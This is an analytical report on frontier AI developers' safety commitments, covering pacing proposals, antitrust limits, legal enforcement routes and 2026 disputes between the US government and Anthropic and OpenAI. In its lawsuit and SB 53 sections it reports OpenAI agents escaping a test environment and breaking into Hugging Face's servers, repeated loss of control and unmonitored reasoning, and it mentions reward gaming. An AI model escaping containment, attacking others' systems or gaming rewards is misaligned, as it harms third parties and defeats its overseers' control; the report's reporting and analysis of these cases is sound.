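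OpenAI's suggested measure is perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. Developers can calculate it after pretraining, when a model learns from a huge body of text, and before they train it further to solve problems and follow instructions. Earlier in November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's own figures and conceded that publishing them would give competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes this passage approvingly.

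Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's figures for pretraining loss, essentially the same measure, and said he was eager to collaborate. But he argued that loss is a poor limit on its own because it does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which developers reward a model for doing tasks well.

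The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported Kaplan's examples in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss (0.904 and 0.902) but score 127 and 149 on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many capability tests. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss, 0.876, but scores 137, so a limit based on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. Kaplan also warned that developers could game the measure, and that a cap on pretraining would push them towards more reinforcement learning, which can teach a model to pursue high scores if the rewards are flawed.

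A cap might still slow progress considerably. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimated that open-weight models gain capability about half as fast when their perplexity stays the same. If this held for the leading developers, a cap could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure whether it would hold, particularly if a cap made companies put all their effort into the later stages of training.

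Kaplan would combine several measures, including capability tests on finished models, direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and outside auditors based at the company. He also disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, the threshold in California's SB 53. Compute thresholds therefore appear to have a similar weakness.

Meanwhile, Amodei had turned to legislation, setting out principles for a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), also published on 30 November. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) lists his proposals, which include government power to block unsafe models and a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a developer uses a powerful new model to build its successor. Amodei still opposes a full pause, arguing that authoritarian states must not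 build the technology first. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders, by contrast, have a bill to ban AI too powerful for humans to control.

A law addresses the rivalry problem more directly than an agreement among developers, because it applies even to companies that would rather not join. An agreement could come sooner, but it has a legal difficulty.

### Why competition law gets in the way

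Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, prohibits agreements among competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts are especially hostile to agreements that limit output, and a joint promise to delay better models looks a lot like one. Good intentions are a poor defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that such bidding would lead to unsafe structures. The Supreme Court held that the danger of competition itself could not justify a restraint. Private plaintiffs who win such cases can recover three times their losses.

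The law leaves developers some room. Agreements on how to test a model, or on sharing information about attacks, are easier to defend because they do not in themselves limit what anyone sells. Competitors may generally lobby together for legislation. A company may also slow down on its own, and Kaplan describes Pachocki's idea as each laboratory individually adopting common limits. Acting individually is safer than making a joint promise, but not entirely safe, since a court can infer an agreement from parallel conduct if there is other evidence of one. A company that publicly offers to stop if its rivals stop takes a larger risk.

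A government can reduce the antitrust risk by sponsoring the agreement under a statute. Section 708 of the US Defense Production Act of 1950 allows the president to bring competitors together to make a voluntary agreement that helps provide for the national defence. The president must first find a threat to national defence or to preparedness for it. The attorney general, after consulting the chair of the Federal Trade Commission, must also find that no agreement with less effect on competition would serve the purpose. Officials supervise the meetings and keep records. Companies that act within the agreement have a defence against antitrust claims. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used this power in 2020 to let medical equipment suppliers coordinate during the pandemic.

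An agreement of this kind would protect AI developers much more firmly than the White House accord's sentence about regular meetings. The act's definition of national defence includes protecting critical infrastructure, so an agreement on securing model weights or preventing cyberattacks might fit fairly easily. A general slowdown would be harder to justify, because the US government regards a lead in AI as a matter of national security. Section 708 gives no protection under European competition law and would not bind Chinese developers. Officials decide when to use it and whom to invite, so it could favour some companies over others.

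### Scores against the 2023 commitments

The most detailed study of whether companies keep such promises is *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025). It scored all 16 signatories of the 2023 White House pledge, including Apple, which joined in July 2024. The researchers divided the pledge's eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has a programme for detecting insider threats, and looked for evidence in what the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored every company independently, agreed in about three-quarters of cases, and settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors.

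The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, followed by Anthropic at 80%, Google at 77% and Microsoft at 73%. Amazon and Meta each scored 67%, Nvidia 50% and Apple 13%. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69%, compared with 45% for the eight that joined in September 2023.

The results varied a lot by subject. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where they averaged 17% and 11 of them scored zero. They also did badly on rewarding outsiders who report vulnerabilities (34%), which is surprising because a company that runs such a scheme has good reason to advertise it. There was evidence that OpenAI and Anthropic shared non-public information with the government, through their testing agreements, but no such evidence for the other companies. The best result, 92% for marking AI-generated content, overstates what the companies did, because half of them made no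 audio or image models and met the commitment by default.

A company that scored zero in this study may still have kept its promise, because a zero means only that Wang and colleagues found no adequate public evidence. A company may, for example, protect its weights very well and prefer not to explain how. The companies had promised public reporting under only one of the eight commitments. In other respects the scoring was generous. Meta received a point for protecting children because it has partnerships with child-safety organisations, although the encryption on its platforms makes some abuse impossible to detect.

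The study also cannot show whether the pledge changed anything. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories scored higher because their existing practices were closer to the commitments. This explanation fits the bargaining model, which predicts that when a law is unlikely, the companies that can easily meet the commitments sign first and the commitments stay easy to meet. Wang and colleagues recommend that signatories report publicly after six months on what they did for each commitment, especially what they changed.

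### What became of the Seoul commitments

The Seoul commitments are easier to check because signatories had until February 2025 to publish a safety framework. In December 2025, METR counted 20 signatories, including four that had joined after the summit, but only 12 companies with a published framework. Eight signatories, including Zhipu AI, therefore seem to have had no published framework ten months after the deadline. METR's count does not show how many of the 12 published on time.

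Signatories had also promised to set risk thresholds and to stop developing or deploying a model if they could not keep its risks below them. METR found no capability thresholds in the frameworks of Cohere, Naver and Nvidia, and no conditions for halting development in those of Amazon, Cohere, Naver and xAI. Cohere's framework also lacked conditions for halting deployment, so it contained very little of what the company had promised in Seoul.

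More recent assessments are harsher but less systematic. ARI writes that all three leading developers have weakened or sidestepped their own safety promises in the past two years. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, compares six ways of governing AI, from criminal sentencing tools to the EU's AI Act, and rates developers' voluntary commitments the weakest institutional design of the six. Rost was the only rater and offers the wider patterns as hypotheses. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), whose contributors include Alibaba Cloud, Baidu and Huawei, calls for coordinated verification so that outsiders can check safety commitments and track them over time.

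### Broken, revised or impossible to test

Failing to publish a framework by an agreed date is one of the clearest breaches on record, because both the promise and the failure are public. But the consequences seem to have been few. Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, which did publish, gained no obvious advantage over the signatories that did not.

Anthropic, by contrast, announced its change of policy in February 2026. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, had committed it to pause training more capable models if its safeguards did not keep up. The revised policy dropped the commitment to pause unilaterally, and separated what Anthropic would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do. Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace and the world might be less safe. It also said that governments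 had acted on AI safety more slowly than it had hoped. METR's December 2025 count of eight frameworks with conditions for halting development predates this change and includes Anthropic's earlier policy.

ARI draws a different lesson from such changes. It argues that companies that may benefit from weak oversight cannot write the rules that bind them, and points out that no external standard stopped developers from retreating from their commitments. Anthropic's reasoning about rivals is sound up to a point, and it is the reasoning behind the prisoner's dilemma. But Anthropic already had rivals in 2023, when it made the promise. If competition is a good enough reason to withdraw a commitment to pause, the commitment was unlikely to hold in the situation it was written for.

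Revising a framework openly is still better than quietly neglecting it, since customers, staff and legislators can see what has changed and respond. Companies had also reserved the right to make revisions, as METR found that all 12 frameworks included a policy for updating them. A government that relies on a framework is therefore assured of its terms only until the next version. Anthropic's later conduct was less discouraging than its revision might suggest. By November it had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment, though no commitment required this.

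Many other promises are too vague to break. The 2023 signatories promised to advance privacy and to empower their trust and safety teams, but Wang and colleagues question whether commitments this general are meaningful. They had to create their own standard for an empowered team, and only Google and Inflection met it.

A precise promise can also be impossible to check. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, complains that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date for its delayed training run or will see the new one. Anthropic has also said it will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for research on making future models more capable, but it exempts safety work and decides what counts as safety work. An evaluator inside the company could check both claims if it had enough access.

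The same blog post says, however, that Anthropic probably did move the date. In the prospectus for its share listing, filed in October, the company had mentioned a delay of more than a month, and a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

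## When does a promise become legally binding?

A false statement in a prospectus is one of several ways a developer can face legal action over its promises. A promise's legal force depends on who can sue over it, what they must prove and what they could win. The table sets out the main legal routes in the United States and the EU.

| Route | Who can bring a case | What they must show | Main sanction |
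|---|---|---|---|
| Contract | The other party | A valid agreement and a breach | Damages, or an order to perform |
| Federal deception law | The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | A misleading claim that matters to consumers | An order, with fines for breaking it |
| State consumer law | State attorneys general, often private plaintiffs too | A deceptive or unfair practice | Injunctions and a penalty per violation |
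| Securities law | Investors and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | A misleading statement that matters to investors | Damages and fines |
| California's SB 53 | The state attorney general | A breach of the statute or of the company's own framework | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | The state attorney general | A breach of the act | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations |
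| EU AI Act | The European Commission | A breach of a duty in the act | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

### Contract

An American court will generally enforce a promise as a contract if the other side gave something in return and the terms are definite enough for a judge to recognise a breach. The White House accord of September 2026 meets neither condition. Its text records nothing that the government gave the six companies, and a duty to "empower" a team is too vague to enforce. Courts sometimes enforce a promise without an exchange when somebody reasonably relied on it and lost out, but it is hard to identify anyone who has spent money because Meta promised to form a board committee. Members of the public also usually can't sue on a contract between other people unless those people meant to give them that right.

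Testing agreements come closer to being binding, because the developer provides a model and CAISI provides expertise that the company could not easily buy elsewhere. To be enforceable, an agreement would have to state which models it covers, when the agency receives them and in what condition. The official who signs it would need authority to bind the agency. The agreement would also need a remedy, which is harder to specify because contract damages compensate for a loss, and CAISI loses no money when a model arrives three weeks late. The parties could fix a sum in advance, but courts reject sums that look like punishment rather than a fair estimate of the harm. They would probably do better to agree that a judge may order the company to hand over the model.

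OpenAI made an agreement with California in October 2025 that has most of these features. OpenAI wanted to turn its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a company that pursues a stated mission as well as profit. A nonprofit controls OpenAI, and the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, supervises charitable assets, so he could have objected to the change. In the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), he agreed not to object, and OpenAI accepted duties in return. The nonprofit's safety and security committee can halt the release of a model even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. OpenAI must give 21 days' notice before certain changes of control or mission. A court in San Francisco settles disputes, and neither party can end the agreement alone. Britain's non-binding agreements with developers are also called memoranda of understanding,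 so the title doesn't show whether an agreement is binding.

The agreement states no penalty. If OpenAI broke it, Bonta would have to ask the court for an order, or argue that he had withheld his objection based on false information. Some clauses, such as the promise to "continue to undertake measures" to protect teenagers, would also be hard to enforce. Others are easy to check; for example, parallel conditions in the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) require the nonprofit to have, within a year, at least two directors who are not on the company's board. The advocacy group Not For Private Gain (2026) reported that OpenAI still had only one after ten months.

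That director, Zico Kolter, chairs the safety committee. He testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Sam Altman that the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed, and that nobody had resisted. This suggests the arrangement has some practical effect. But California could get it only because OpenAI's corporate history left it needing something from the attorney general. Anthropic and Google have never had the same need, so nothing comparable binds them.

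### Deception

A company can face a case over a public promise even if it has signed no contract. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits deceptive practices. Under the FTC's test, a statement or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably, on a matter that affects their choices. The agency need not prove that the company meant to deceive. It has long brought such cases against companies that broke their own privacy policies.

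To meet this test, a safety promise must be specific and must matter to customers. "Safety is core to our mission" is probably too general to mislead anyone, but a customer could rely on a statement that outside experts test every major model before release. Someone choosing a chatbot may not care how well the company guards its model weights, although a bank might. A company can escape the duty by withdrawing the promise. When Anthropic announced in February 2026 that it was dropping its commitment to pause unilaterally, it removed most of the basis for a later claim that it had misled people about pausing.

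The sanction for a first offence is mild. The FTC usually obtains an order telling the company to stop, and can seek substantial fines only if the company breaks the order. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the Supreme Court held that the agency could not use its usual method of going directly to court to recover customers' money. Private citizens can't sue under the FTC Act.

In October 2026 the FTC subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI in an investigation it had begun that summer. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* reports that the agency wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* adds that it asked for marketing materials. An investigator would need both sets of documents to compare what the companies told customers with what they did, so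 the agency may well be considering a deception case. Axios later reported that the FTC had also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and sent similar demands to people at other AI companies.

Florida sued OpenAI and Altman personally in June 2026, on ten counts that include deceptive practices, negligence and fraudulent misrepresentation. PPC Land (2026) reports that the state seeks up to $10,000 per violation. Most of the case concerns harm to ChatGPT's users, but one allegation concerns a safety pledge. OpenAI had promised 20% of its computing power to a team working on controlling highly capable AI. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) alleges that the team received only 1% to 2%, much of it on old chips.

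A promise is far easier to test when it includes a number, though the terms of this one are open to dispute. In 2023 OpenAI pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, to be used over four years, and it dissolved the team after less than one year. Florida would also have to connect the pledge to people who used ChatGPT, and few of them are likely to have chosen it because of the pledge. The state's evidence comes from a magazine article, so it would need witnesses or internal records to prove that OpenAI provided less than it promised.

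### The cases over the Hugging Face hack

Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November over a July attack in which its agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's servers. The complaint says about 700 agents were involved, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026), and OpenAI had told Bonta's office that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports Bonta's argument that the attack was foreseeable because OpenAI chose to test dangerous models in a flawed environment without proper oversight.

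Bonta's first claim is that OpenAI's promises about safety and security were deceptive. He brings it under California's Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful and unfair business practices as well as fraudulent ones. His second claim is public nuisance, which lets a court stop conduct that harms a considerable number of people, whatever the company promised, so he could win on it even if every statement OpenAI made was too vague to count as a promise.

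Bonta is asking for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted 80 incidents, that would be only $200,000 per defendant. But California courts can count each misleading communication as a violation, as they did in a pelvic implant case that left Johnson & Johnson with about $302 million in penalties in 2022. Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up profits from the alleged misconduct and change how it operates. A court order on testing would probably matter more to the company than the fines.

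OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major laboratory has identified, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). This is a fair concern about using lawsuits to set safety rules, because a judgment binds only the defendant. But Not For Private Gain argues that OpenAI's incident was the most serious known so far. It also says that staff linked suspicious activity to the evaluation in June but advised that stopping it was unnecessary. Unlike a general rule, a lawsuit lets a court examine facts like these.

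A nonprofit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), had already sued over the same hack in September. Lotz (2026), in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*, quoted LASST's argument that OpenAI "is responsible for the conduct of its agents". The group wants a court order that would keep those agents out of other people's systems and change how OpenAI develops its models. OpenAI says the case has no merit.

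LASST was not the hackers' target, so it has to explain how the hack hurt it. It says it had to divert resources to informing regulators and the public, according to The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI sued by safety group over autonomous hack of Hugging Face*. Private plaintiffs under California's Unfair Competition Law must have lost money or property, and the state's Supreme Court held in 2023 that staff time an organisation diverts to fight a practice can qualify. If courts accept that argument here, advocacy groups could enforce the law when an attorney general prefers not to.

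Public Citizen and three other plaintiffs filed a much broader suit on 12 November, against OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division. They want the court to stop the companies from developing or deploying anything more capable than their best current models. *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone* (Athrappully, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs rely on the Unfair Competition Law and on state policies against public nuisances and unauthorised computer access. They also cite a California law that bars developers from arguing in their defence that the AI acted on its own.

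The nonprofits' case depends more on admissions than on broken promises. Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division* notes that the plaintiffs quote Amodei and Musk on AI's potential to destroy civilization. A judge may accept that the risk is serious and still hesitate to halt an industry under a general business statute, particularly when legislators have already chosen milder rules. Florida's request is narrower and perhaps easier to grant. In September, the state asked a judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight, and the motion was still pending in mid-November.

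### Statements to investors

Investors can sue a company that misleads them, and developers that sell shares to the public make many statements about safety in the process. Under the SEC's Rule 10b-5, investors must show that the company made a materially false or misleading statement, that it knew this or was reckless about it, and that they relied on the statement and lost money because of it. The SEC can also sue under the rule, but does not have to show reliance or loss.

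The rules for a public offering are stricter. Under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, people who buy shares can recover losses if the registration statement, which includes the prospectus, contained a material falsehood, without having to prove that the company knew about it. Federal law gives many corporate forecasts a safe harbour if they carry suitable warnings, but not forecasts made in an initial public offering. If Anthropic goes ahead with its listing, a description of its safety practices in the registration statement will therefore carry more legal risk than the same words on its website.

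Under securities law, a company's safety claims can lead to large payments. In 2022 Boeing paid $200 million to settle SEC charges that it had misled investors about the 737 MAX after a fatal crash, without admitting or denying the charges. But the law protects people who buy shares, and the damages they can win in private lawsuits depend on how much they lose. If a developer skipped a promised test and its share price rose, investors would have no loss to claim. Securities law also doesn't require a company to keep its safety commitments, only to avoid misleading people about them.

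Investor protection encourages companies to disclose risks frankly, but those disclosures can be used against them elsewhere. In a filing of 10 November, Anthropic warned that a catastrophic AI incident might be too costly for the whole insurance industry to cover. That warning would make it harder for investors to claim later that they hadn't been told. Two days later, Public Citizen and the other plaintiffs cited the filing in their attempt to stop Anthropic's work.

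### Statutes that enforce a company's own framework

SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, goes beyond deception law because California need not show that anybody was misled. *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, as reproduced by Public.Law, makes a large developer liable for a penalty if it fails to publish a required document or report an incident, makes a prohibited false statement, or fails to comply with its own framework. The penalty depends on the severity of the violation, up to $1 million.

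Only the attorney general can bring a case over non-compliance. The National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) confirms that the act gives private citizens no right to do so, although whistleblowers can sue an employer that retaliates against them. This protection matters because many breaches would be visible only from inside the company. CSIS found no equivalent protection in New York's law.

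The maximum penalty is only 0.2% of a year's revenue for the smallest company subject to the act's main duties, and OpenAI and Anthropic earn many times more than that company. An analysis by the California Assembly shows that legislators cut the figure from $10 million and added an exception for false statements made reasonably and in good faith. A developer that considered only the fine would often find it cheaper to break an expensive commitment. The publicity of a state lawsuit and the information it might reveal are probably a greater deterrent.

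Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, reported a complaint by the Midas Project, a watchdog group. The group said OpenAI had committed to publishing risk assessments but had not done so for its new Astra models, and that the missing assessments included one on the danger of losing control of a model. If the Midas Project is right, the attorney general may already have a case, and would need little more than the commitment and proof that the documents were missing.

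The Hugging Face hack exposed a larger gap. Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reported that SB 53 did not apply to it. For example, the act's reporting duty covers loss of control that causes death or bodily injury, but the hack seems to have physically injured nobody. According to the Assembly's analysis, amendments had narrowed some categories of incident to those that actually result in harm. This probably helps explain why neither of Bonta's claims was brought directly under SB 53, the one state law written for frontier developers.

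New York's RAISE Act will work similarly from 1 January 2027. Large developers must "implement, publish, and adhere to" a framework, according to Davis Polk (2026). Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 and, in March 2026, signed amendments that brought it closer to California's law. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the amendments cut the maximum penalties to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, a tenth of the original figures.

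New York gives a regulator a larger role than California does. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes broad powers for the state's Department of Financial Services to write and enforce rules. The department could use them to make vague duties more precise without a new statute, provided it stays within the act. California left more of that work to the companies. Ziosi's *Trust but Verify* (2026) treats the level of detail in frameworks as one of the main choices California still has to make in carrying out SB 53.

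### The European model

The EU's AI Act binds developers of the most capable models whether or not they have promised anything. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice only gives them a way to show that they comply. A company that signs the code but ignores it loses its simplest evidence of compliance and may face a fine for breaching the act itself, but it has not broken a contract with the Commission.

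By August 2025, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Mistral AI had signed the code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, leaving out those on transparency and copyright. Meta refused, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the act. The Commission has told companies that haven't signed to expect more requests for information. Signing also benefits companies more directly, because the Commission must take commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine.

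The Commission's power to fine model developers began on 2 August 2026, a year after the duties took effect, and models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. For a company with worldwide turnover of $20 billion, the maximum fine of 3% is $600 million, or 600 times the highest penalty for a single violation in California. The Commission can also order a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A company facing such measures may offer commitments, which the Commission can make binding by a formal decision. The company can challenge a fine before the EU's Court of Justice, which makes the final decision.

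*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) covers the EU and 19 other jurisdictions that host no frontier developer. Among them, only the EU imposes a binding duty on developers to evaluate their models, and just 22% of the provisions in the sample are in binding law. The paper also cites Anton Leicht, a critic of the European approach, who argues that enforcement against frontier developers is politically fragile. A $600 million fine on an American company would anger Washington, and a developer may reasonably doubt that the Commission would impose it. The law's deterrent effect therefore depends on the Commission's willingness to impose fines as well as on their size.

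### Will companies promise less?

A law that enforces companies' own promises makes ambitious promises legally riskier. Under SB 53, a developer that writes "we will stop training if our safeguards fail" takes on a duty that the attorney general can enforce, while one that writes "we will consider appropriate measures" takes on almost none. Lawyers will therefore tend to recommend the vaguer wording.

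Not For Private Gain believes this has happened at OpenAI. In May 2026 the company published a Frontier Governance Framework to comply with SB 53 and the EU's code. The group calls it a weaker version of OpenAI's older Preparedness Framework. The older document commits OpenAI to stop developing a model that reaches a critical level of capability, and the new one does not. OpenAI was to work with third parties on evaluations under the older framework, but under the new one it "may solicit" their input. The older framework also covers models OpenAI uses internally, while the new one mostly covers those it releases. This last difference matters because the models that attacked Hugging Face were unreleased.

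The comparison comes from a critic of OpenAI, and it doesn't prove why the company chose the narrower wording. The Preparedness Framework remained in effect, and OpenAI paused some training and evaluation when Astra approached the critical level for hacking. Fear of SB 53's fines alone is also an unconvincing motive. If OpenAI saw a 10% chance of breaking a commitment once and was sure it would be fined for doing so, the expected cost would be at most $100,000. The same 10% chance of a $600 million European fine would cost $60 million, which is more likely to influence how a company drafts a document. Bad publicity and private lawsuits could also have influenced the wording.

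A duty to publish prevents developers from simply promising nothing. SB 53 requires large developers to have a framework, review it every year, and explain how they assess risk thresholds and apply mitigations, but the framework can still be vague. Legislators can address this by setting minimum content, as the EU does through duties that apply regardless of what a company writes. However, companies may treat the minimum as sufficient, and the rules may not cover dangers that emerge after they are written.

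OpenAI has asked for a higher legal minimum. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that in August the company called for SB 53 to require monitoring of models during training and evaluation for attempts to break into other people's systems. Not For Private Gain notes that OpenAI's own monitors of its models' reasoning were not running on the evaluations that led to the hack. The proposal would require both OpenAI and its rivals to take a precaution that OpenAI had failed to take. This is self-interested, but it would also remove much of the competitive disadvantage of promising more than other companies do.

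Deception law provides some backup because it also covers voluntary promises. OpenAI could still face a claim if it told customers that it followed the Preparedness Framework when it did not. But a company can avoid such claims by saying less. The Public Citizen suit gives executives another reason to stay silent, since it uses their public warnings against them. SB 53's exception for statements made reasonably and in good faith reduces that risk only under SB 53. A legislature could also prevent plaintiffs from using a company's safety reports as evidence, but this would make it harder for people injured by a model to prove their case.

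## What happened when the US government dealt with developers case by case in 2026?

The federal government has no frontier AI statute like California's or New York's. When US officials wanted something from a developer in 2026, they dealt with one company at a time, using procurement law, export controls and informal requests. Between February and June, they excluded Anthropic from military work, caused it to withdraw two models worldwide, and persuaded OpenAI to hold back a launch.

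### The Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon gave the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's usage policy for this work came to allow many uses, including offensive cyber operations, but it always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits were purely contractual. According to Judge Rita Lin's August *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), Anthropic can't enforce them technically or see how the Pentagon uses the model. The Pentagon doesn't seem to have found the limits dangerous at first, since it gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance while they were in force.

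In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept a clause permitting "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law did not anticipate. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made a similar clause compulsory in every Pentagon contract for AI services, so the demand formally applied to all developers.

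On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on the 27th to accept. If it refused, he threatened to declare the company a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, because the first implies that Claude is too dangerous to buy and the second that the government can't do without it.

Amodei refused publicly on the 26th. The next day, 73 minutes before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth then banned companies that do business with the military from "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Taken literally, the ban would have prevented a firm that sold boots to the army from using Claude for payroll.

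The paperwork came afterwards. Emil Michael, the under secretary who had led the negotiations, set out the case against Anthropic in a four-page memo dated 2 March, and Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. On 4 March Michael sent Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here".

By then agencies including the Treasury and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had begun ending their use of Claude. More than 100 business customers told Anthropic they were worried about being associated with it, and the company estimated that it could lose several billion dollars in 2026 revenue if the measures stood.

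### Two courts and two statutes

Hegseth had used two procurement laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March. The courts' rulings conflict, partly because the laws define a supply-chain risk differently.

| | Federal district court, San Francisco | Federal appeals court, Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Law at issue | Section 3252 of the defence procurement code | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
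| Who may pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they may do | Sabotage, or otherwise "subvert" a system | Sabotage, or otherwise "manipulate" a product |
| Ruling | 27 August: designation unlawful | 25 September: designation lawful, by 2 votes to 1 |
| Free speech and due process | The government violated both | The government violated neither |

Michael's memo had warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude in the middle of a military operation. The government backed away from this claim during the lawsuit. Anthropic showed that it has no access to a model once the Pentagon has deployed it, and the government conceded that Claude is no riskier than any other "black box" model. The government's remaining argument was that officials could no longer trust the company. Lin found that the distrust came mainly from Anthropic's criticism of the Pentagon in the press, and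 concluded that the government had unlawfully punished it for speaking. She also found that Anthropic should have had a chance to respond before the sanctions took effect. She wrote that the Pentagon was free to buy from someone else, but not to impose these sanctions.

The appeals court in Washington was more deferential from the start. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), it refused in April to suspend the designation, weighing the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judges managing the military's AI supply during a war. In September, Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that training a model to refuse certain tasks counts as manipulating it. He rejected Anthropic's argument that the law requires a bad motive, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit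 Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026). ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the judges had no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions" but thought only its actions mattered.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law was not aimed at "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (quoted in ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026).

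The majority had a point about training, which affects what a model refuses to do. An officer who discovers a refusal during an operation has a serious problem. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, argues that a company can't embed itself in military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations". But a buyer can plan around restrictions that a supplier states openly, or choose another supplier, and Hegseth told Anthropic in February that he had many other suppliers.

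The majority's reading also applies well beyond Anthropic, since the leading developers all train their models to refuse some requests. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* (2026) suggests that the government could use the act against American suppliers whose restrictions conflict with what it wants. If so, the Pentagon could lawfully exclude almost any developer, and the secretary would largely decide which.

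For now, the Pentagon may remove Claude from its systems and forbid contractors to use it in Pentagon work, while the rest of the government may use it. Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse expects the court to grant the rehearing, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). The request still appears to be pending.

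The government has also restricted the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Howard and Lerman (2026), in *DeepSeek Order Raises Stakes For AI Supply Chain Diligence*, see this as a sign that supply-chain powers are becoming more important. A foreign company is closer to the kind of target Congress had in mind when it wrote section 3252.

### OpenAI's contract

OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. In July it published principles for this work, under which its contracts prohibit mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). By this account, OpenAI obtained limits similar to the two Anthropic had insisted on, plus a third.

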